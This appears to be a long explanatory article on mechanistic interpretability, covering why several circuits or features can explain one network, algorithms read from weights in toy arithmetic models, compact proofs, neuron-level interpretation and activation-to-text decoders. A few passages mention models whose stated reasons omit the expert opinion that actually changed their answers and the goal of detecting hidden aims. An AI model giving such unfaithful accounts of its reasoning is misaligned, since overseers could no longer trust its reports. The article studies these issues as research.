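On one reading, $h_1$ is OR, $h_2$ is AND, and the output is true when $h_1$ is true and $h_2$ is false. If we change only the labels, counting 0 as "true" for $h_2$, then $h_2$ is "not both" and the output is true when both neurons are true.

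Another reading is that $h_1$ is true when it is 1 and false when it is 0 or 2. Then $h_1$ computes XOR and the output copies it. This also fits all four inputs, but it wrongly implies that $h_2$ makes no difference. When the inputs are 0 and 1, setting $h_2$ to 1 changes the output from 1 to −1.

The average of 535.8 doesn't show how many readings conflict in this way. Two circuits can both be sufficient without contradicting each other. They conflict when someone also claims that the network relies on one and not the other.

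### Several sufficient sets of neurons

Language models have far more possible circuits, which makes ties more likely. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The argument resembles this invented case. Suppose 30 connections each add a whole number from 1 to 100 to the score of the right answer. There are over a billion ways to select some of them, but the total cannot exceed 3,000, so a huge number of selections must have the same total. Selections with different totals can also produce the same answer, as long as the right answer still scores highest.

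Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such ties in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The study built on a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons made a larger model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz used similar questions, which a model can answer by first working out an intermediate answer such as "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and overwrote every possible subset of them, 4,096 in all, with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one.

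Overwriting all 12 neurons made the models favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, overwriting either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough. Such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer only slightly, but in 4 of the 13 where it favored that answer more strongly. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative.

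Separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change a model's answer and still belong to one mechanism. In these models, the effects of the neurons roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons can take 1 point off the right answer's lead. If the lead is 4, any five neurons reverse it, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, so any two successful groups must overlap. A single mechanism made of all 12 neurons would therefore produce the pattern that Yavuz found, and neither group of five would be the whole mechanism, even though each is enough to reverse a lead of 4.

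### Features that depend on the starting weights

Learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, raise the same problem. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn substantially different features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often separately trained autoencoders learn the same features. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Each learned 16,384 features. About 52 percent of the features had a close match in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, while about 10 percent had one in at most 5 percent. After longer training, about 8 percent of features were still unstable.

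Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, or fragments of words, for 38.9 percent of unstable features and 11.3 percent of stable ones.

As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same *subspace*, meaning the set of all activations that combining them can produce. Different features can do this in the same way that different pairs of directions can describe the same map. A place 3 kilometres east and 1 kilometre north of here is also 2.83 kilometres north-east and then 1.41 kilometres south-east. Both pairs of directions can reach every point, so the map gives no reason to prefer one pair.

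Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 nearly every time, but a feature learned from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that a shared subspace can make individual features unstable. The researchers don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The unstable features there spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and agreement on a region that large is much less informative than agreement on a plane.

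Two autoencoders that differ only in the axes they use for the same region describe the same activations. Their users disagree when one says that later layers respond to "east" as a unit and the other says the same of "north-east". Intervening on each direction could test these claims.

Stability alone isn't enough to show which features are right. In one older type of autoencoder, fewer than 1 percent of the features were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Stability is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

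### Equivalent theories and missing tests

Physicists have long worked with different formulations of one theory. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, Lagrange's method starts from the position $x$ and the velocity $v$, while Hamilton's starts from the position and the momentum $p$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \qquad\qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

The two methods apply different rules to these expressions. Lagrange's gives $m\,dv/dt = -kx$, and Hamilton's gives $dx/dt = p/m$ and $dp/dt = -kx$. Since $p = mv$, both predict the same motion. Their predictions still match if someone stiffens the spring or pushes the weight, so no experiment on the spring favours either method. Most physicists use whichever is more convenient, much as Ptolemy treated his two arrangements of the sun's circles as interchangeable.

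If all the rival explanations of a network were like this, underdetermination would do little harm. But many rivals predict different results for an intervention nobody has tried yet, and a physicist wouldn't call two such theories equivalent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating the problem as a statistical one. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. On the statistical view, an explanation is an estimate from limited data, so researchers should check whether the data could single out one explanation and, if not, report all that fit.

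Researchers should also run the same analysis on a network with random weights. In one such test, researchers used probes on the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the result at any layer from that of 100 randomised copies of BERT.

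*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can pass the same tests. The method may allow so many possible explanations that several fit the same data, or the network itself may have several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper illustrates the second case with a network that copies an input $X$, either 0 or 1, to two parts, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The table compares the network with circuits in which the omitted parts are set to 0.

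| | Output for $X=0$ | Output for $X=1$ | Output for $X=0$ with $A$ set to 1 | Output for $X=0$ with $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits give the right outputs without interventions. Two of them are equally small, and swapping the names $A$ and $B$ turns one into the other without changing the network, so no rule that treats the two parts alike can choose between them. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network under every intervention, so the interventions rule out the two smaller ones.

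A researcher who only ablated one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither $A$ nor $B$ matters, because whichever part remains still carries the input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods based on such interventions systematically miss causes that have a duplicate.

A realist, who thinks the network runs one particular algorithm, can take encouragement from this example, because the tie came from weak tests and better tests ended it. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that this position is possible, but replies that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But we knew which interventions to try here, and in a large network we may not, because a pathway may matter only in certain contexts.

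The 159 mappings are harder for the realist to dismiss, because they passed every interchange intervention in the test. Stricter limits on alignment maps might eliminate some of them, since an unrestricted map can match a network to any algorithm. A proof from the weights may settle other cases. The realist's reply is a reason to keep looking for better tests, but it doesn't show that such tests will always leave only one explanation.

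### Simplicity and other tie-breakers

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. In the example with $A$ and $B$, this preference rules out the only correct circuit, because the smallest circuit omits a redundant part of the network. Training doesn't necessarily remove such parts, as GPT-2's backup heads show. Méloux and colleagues also found that many incompatible circuits remained when they kept only the smallest ones.

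The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs with circuits made of single neurons. The coarser circuits were similar across inputs to the same task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they mostly contained the same MLPs. The neuron circuits were distinctive for each task but varied across inputs.

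Models with few nonzero weights do not necessarily use one compact circuit for each task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that such models still used different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Those circuits overlapped more than in less sparse models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing the same parts for many purposes instead of solving each task in one way.

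Simplicity is one of several *explanatory virtues*, qualities that make one explanation better than another when both fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) collects virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and uses them to compare interpretability methods. Besides simplicity, the virtues include how much an explanation covers and how hard it is to change its details without making its predictions worse.

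These virtues are useful for choosing between explanations, but they don't always identify a single best one. Which explanation is simplest depends on the vocabulary. For example, XOR takes one gate if the vocabulary includes an XOR gate, but several if it has only AND, OR and NOT. Preferring explanations that cover more behaviour has better support, since Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to perform several tasks.

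Behaviour off distribution seems a better way to choose between explanations, because it depends on the network and not on anyone's taste. A series of online posts tried this on a small XOR network. *poking and editing the circuits* reports that tests based only on inputs and outputs could not distinguish the two leading circuits, and that a circuit could match the network closely on one range of inputs and diverge from it on another. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that interventions helped distinguish the circuits. Testing unfamiliar inputs can refute a circuit, but if two circuits pass, there is always a wider range of inputs on which they might differ.

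### Different circuits with one mechanism

Two circuits can look different because the search method is noisy. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones, or adding and removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit. Wu and colleagues reduced this variation by improving how the method scores connections.

They also found that some alarming faithfulness scores come from dividing by a small number. Suppose a change in the prompt raises the model's preference for a word by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit's response is 21 times the model's, although the two differ by only 0.2.

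Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model does. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". They divided words into four groups by how common they were in the training text and added a fifth, mixed group. They searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

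In the largest model, two circuits for the same group shared on average 38.5 percent of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 36.6 percent shared by circuits for different groups. This low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Adding the connections found for only one group to the core shared by all the circuits raised accuracy on the other groups by 81 to 97 percent as much as on that group. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also exchange activations between groups without disrupting the task.

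To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. This makes the copying result convincing at the level of connections between components, though the model could still treat rare words differently at particular positions or in features inside a component.

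Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale combined published choices of search method, ablation, score and other settings in 15,840 ways. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. About 48 percent of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and about 44 percent to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 percent of their combined connections, and their functional agreement was close to chance.

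These statements conflict if each is meant to describe where most of the computation happens. But a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, too few to join the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, so some may be fragments from different ends of one pathway. Circuit size doesn't explain all the disagreement, however. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they involved, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

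Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with fixed settings and changed the words, while Mahale changed the settings. One mechanism could handle both rare and common words even if many reasonable settings fail to recover a whole mechanism.

A model sometimes uses different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task can have a low faithfulness score on another. Its method therefore groups prompts by how the model processes them, then looks for a circuit in each group. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two sets of templates for making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits overlapped substantially within each set but hardly at all between the two. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to make the model favour plural verbs,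 but it favoured singular ones.

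## Explanations derived from the network's own weights

When several explanations pass every experiment, researchers can look for further evidence in the weights, which determine what a network does on every input, including untested ones. In small networks trained on arithmetic, they have worked out whole algorithms from the weights and even proved guarantees about the networks' behavior. In language models, they have so far mostly looked for parts that people can understand individually.

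### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $P$. On a clock, where $P$ is 12, 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with $P = 113$, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs first and learned to answer the others only much later, a delay researchers call *grokking*.

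From the weights, they worked out that the network turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ for some whole number $k$, called the frequency. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine and then combines two angles using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

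On a clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 becomes 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 becomes 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87. Adding the scores from a second frequency, $k = 5$, widens the gap. The right answer then scores 2, its neighbours score 0 and no other answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

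The matrix that turns the neurons' activations into scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. The formula also accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the scores. Removing all other frequencies from the scores reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70 percent. The researchers also saw the circular algorithm form during training, well before the network began to answer new pairs correctly.

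### The Clock and the Pizza

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They call the one above the Clock. In the other, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1 itself. Both are on the line that joins 1 and 7 through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The scores are

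$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 and 6 it is 0.87, which shrinks all the scores, but 2 still has the highest. For 3 and 9 it is 0, because the midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One such network, trained with $P = 59$, got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

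Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly when they use all their circles, so Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to tell them apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares the effect on a score of slightly changing the first number's representation with the effect of slightly changing the second's. In the Pizza, only the midpoint matters, so the two effects are the same, whereas in the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. A network with fixed attention scored 99.37 percent on this measure, and one with ordinary attention scored 33.36 percent.

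*Distance irrelevance* is 0 if the right answer's score depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, and 1 if the distance makes no difference. It was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. When the researchers isolated single circles in the first network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent.

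Two papers in 2025 questioned how different the algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one abstract algorithm that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Then Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons of one frequency together, including those in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the total input to a neuron is approximately

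$$\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi) = 2\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)$$

where $\varphi$ varies from neuron to neuron. This depends only on the midpoint, even in the supposed Clock network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but that trained networks don't learn it.

This is good evidence that both networks give their neurons the same kind of information, but Zhong and colleagues' measurements still show that the networks respond differently to small changes. Whether they run one algorithm or two depends on how much of that difference a description may leave out.

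Reading the weights also requires the right coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo $P$ seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies stand out and the network turns out to add on a circle, like networks trained on addition.

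### Networks that combine shuffles

A *group* is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same result as a single operation in the set. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. In 2023, two teams studied networks trained to find the single shuffle that has the same result as two given shuffles done in succession, and they gave different explanations of how the networks do it.

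In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) thought that the network uses *representations*, which assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) thought that it uses *cosets*, which divide a group into sets of equal size. For instance, 24 of the 120 shuffles move the first card to the second position, and a neuron may treat all 24 alike.

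*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) finds that both teams described the individual neurons correctly, but neither explained how the neurons together produce the answer. The first team treated the matrix multiplication as a black box, and the second team's description also fits weights that would give wrong answers.

An invented version with three cards illustrates the unified account. Shuffle $y$ comes first and shuffle $x$ second. The three positions a card can occupy between the shuffles are numbered 0, 1 and 3. Each pair of a starting position and a final position has its own neuron. The neuron takes the number of the middle position that $x$ moves to the final position, and subtracts the number of the middle position where $y$ put the card from the starting position. It outputs the difference if it is positive and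 0 otherwise. This output lowers the score of every answer that moves a card from that starting position to that final position.

Suppose $y$ swaps the first two cards, and $x$ moves the first card to second place, the second to third and the third to first. The neurons then output:

| Start | Finish 1st | Finish 2nd | Finish 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

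The right answer moves the first card to third place, leaves the second where it is and moves the third to first place. The neurons for these three moves all output 0, so the answer loses nothing. Each of the other five possible answers loses at least 1.

The same reasoning works for any two shuffles. With the right answer, the two middle positions are always the same, so every difference is 0. With a wrong answer, some differences are not 0, but they still add up to 0, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. With five cards, one such circuit needs 25 neurons.

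Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing activations, and the encouraging results did not expose the account's gaps. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network for which the account could not be true and got similarly encouraging results, so they used a stricter test.

### Guarantees that use an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that Wu and colleagues later used. A *compact proof* uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy, with less computation than running the network on every input. In the version for shuffles, a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in that network, then how much the real network's scores could differ from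 the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right.

For example, suppose the right answer always leads by 3 in the idealised network. If the program can show that the lead in the real network differs from this by at most 2 on 90 percent of inputs, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 90 percent. The program doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a wrong explanation can't make the guarantee false. It will usually make the guarantee weak, because the idealised network will be far from the real one.

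Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend about 3.4 times as much to a number for each increase of 1 in its value, and copy whatever they attend to. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. The table gives the average guarantees.

| Task | Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
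| Largest number | Try every input | 99.92% | about $2^{47}$ operations |
| Largest number | Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | about $2^{25}$ operations |
| Largest number | Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ operations |
| Shuffles | Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Shuffles | Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Shuffles | Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

For the task of finding the largest number, using part of the explanation reduced the computation by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using more of it reduced the computation by another factor of 16 but weakened the guarantee by 25 percentage points. A better explanation should therefore give a stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation, or the same guarantee for less.

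The guarantee for shuffles averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks and close to zero for roughly half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not match the explanation being tested. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of positions. In others, numbers that should have been the same for all neurons varied. The failed proofs had exposed errors in the explanation that the researchers might otherwise have missed.

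A weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because someone may find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues say this about their own result for cosets. A strong guarantee covers every input and is good evidence that the explanation captures what makes the network accurate. But it doesn't rule out another explanation that could support an equally good proof.

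Researchers have since applied the method to other small networks, but language models present two obstacles. A proof of accuracy needs an exact definition of the right answer, which most prompts don't have. Any explanation also leaves small errors in each component, and unless researchers know how these combine, they have to assume the worst case. Even for the networks that find the largest number, some of the proofs that needed less computation guaranteed only about 0.0003 percent accuracy, although the networks were nearly always right.

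### Dividing the weights into parts

In *parameter decomposition*, a less ambitious method than proof, researchers divide a network's weights into simpler pieces that must add up to the original weights, then study what each piece does. Each piece reads a single pattern from the activations and writes a single pattern.

Adding up correctly isn't enough to identify the pieces. Here are two ways to split one small table of weights:

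$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If the layer's inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece at a time, while the second needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one piece at a time, and the first needs both. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore requires that the network use as few pieces as possible on any input, so the split depends partly on the inputs.

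The pieces that an input doesn't need should also be removable in any combination. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the rule for testing this. On each input, researchers multiply every piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,\xi$$

The estimated importance $g$ and the value $\xi$ are both between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ stays at full strength, while one with $g = 0$ can take any strength from zero to full. The earlier method chose $\xi$ at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also used an adversary that searches for the most damaging values of $\xi$.

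This test excludes invented pieces that cancel out in the sum. A decomposition could otherwise include such a piece and its exact opposite. With the test, if neither counted as important, the adversary could remove one and leave the other, which would change the output. Transcoders are not tested this way, so they can learn mechanisms that the original layer lacks.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For a given accuracy, their decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the standard way. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders', and it split single concepts into several narrow ones less often. It also decomposed attention, which transcoders for MLPs do not cover. Some parts spanned several attention heads and together detected phrases such as "it is". The researchers then edited the part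 of the model involved in predicting emotions by hand, and the model's predictions changed as they intended.

The method's main drawback is that it has not scaled well. According to *Weights Read and Write Features*, which proposes an alternative, the method's pieces are uninterpretable in larger models and poorly suited to editing. Bushnaq and colleagues regard pieces that pass all their tests as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. They add that this requires accepting that networks other than toy models have such mechanisms.

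### The return to single neurons

A simpler way to use a network's own parts is to study its neurons. Many researchers had given this up because of *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped find the best-known evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread.

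Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves appear to have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to come from neurons that grew to cover related cases during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that these estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

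Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studying a Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of those neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and they still found some neurons that each do unrelated jobs.

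inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number per token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Each neuron may be readable, but someone who wants to explain a large model's answer still has far more of them to read.

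*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

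### Real parts with uncertain labels

Neurons are better candidates for a network's own parts than arbitrary directions are, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, for instance, turns the pair (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we rotate the pair 45 degrees counterclockwise, apply ReLU and rotate it back, we get (3, −3) again. The choice of axes therefore affects the computation, not just how we describe it. This argument doesn't extend to the residual stream, where activations are simply added together.

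Studying neurons therefore avoids the risk that the features are artifacts of a transcoder, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar case, a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have unrelated functions. It often responded when the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier words.

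Labels also depend on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection to the Goodfire results and points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits every common use of a neuron may miss a rare but important one.

Even correct labels for every neuron may not explain how the neurons work together. The coset account described real properties of the neurons, but it gave no guarantee of accuracy because it left out how their outputs combine. An explanation built from a network's own parts partly matches the network's computation, since those parts exist and the network uses them. Researchers still have to show that the steps in the explanation match what the parts do together.

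Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions directly on the original network. They ablated neurons, then replaced the missing activations with values that another model predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing activations could repair. The remaining 27 percent reflects what the descriptions left out or what the other model failed to infer from them.

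## Which uses need the mechanism and which need only prediction

Tigges and colleagues predicted activations from neuron descriptions and put them back into the network. Many other tests of explanations only check the predictions. Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how often a model will answer ordinary questions correctly, but not for others, such as checking whether it has a hidden aim.

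### Scoring explanations by prediction

In *automated labelling*, one language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "words about boats". A second model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The closer its predictions are to the real activity, the higher the description scores.

This score doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron. If all the neuron's outgoing weights were set to zero, it would still respond to the same passages and its description would keep the same score, but the neuron would no longer affect the rest of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such scores as evidence of when a feature is active, not of what it does.

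In a *simulation test*, a reader similarly uses a model's stated reasons to predict its answers to related questions. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan is that the applicant's income was too low, the reader should predict that it would approve the same application with a higher income. Most of the models in Eftekharizadeh's experiment would have failed this test, because their explanations almost never mentioned the expert whose opinion had changed their answers. But a model could learn to write "I followed the expert" whenever a prompt mentions one. Readers would then predict its answers better, even if it had learned to write that sentence separately from learning to use the expert's opinion.

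### Decoders that turn activations into text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model had learned a guessing game in which it hints at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word.

Such successes are hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text alone. In the guessing game, it might work out "tree" from the hints, as a player would.

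Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which they report as

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

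Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The decoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A decoder can score well with text that is mostly false, even though Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Normally, both copies of the model start by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude write false statements instead. The resulting decoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even for the normal decoder, only 7.6 percent of claims were plausible, down from 21 percent before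 the training on reconstruction.

Most of the score seems to come from the final paragraph, which usually quotes the last word of the passage. A decoder trained to write only that paragraph scored 0.67. But the training does remove some nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to all of Claude's guesses, the sentence disappeared early in training, probably because it took up space without helping reconstruction.

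The claims from Anthropic's decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were more truthful, although its reconstruction score was only 0.61. Its claims about the theme of a passage were plausible 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims about a person or thing in the passage and 24 percent for claims about a detail. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to how truthful a decoder's claims are.

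Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check important findings in other ways. For example, when Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the decoder's text mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, turned both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they intended. This is evidence that the activation carries a plan to say "rabbit", but it doesn't support the other claims in the text.

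### An intervention that uses a dormant pathway

An intervention can also give the predicted result without revealing how a network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input. The network has three hidden units, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Unit $h_1$ copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit $h_2$ can affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs, so only $h_3$ passes the input on.

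| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
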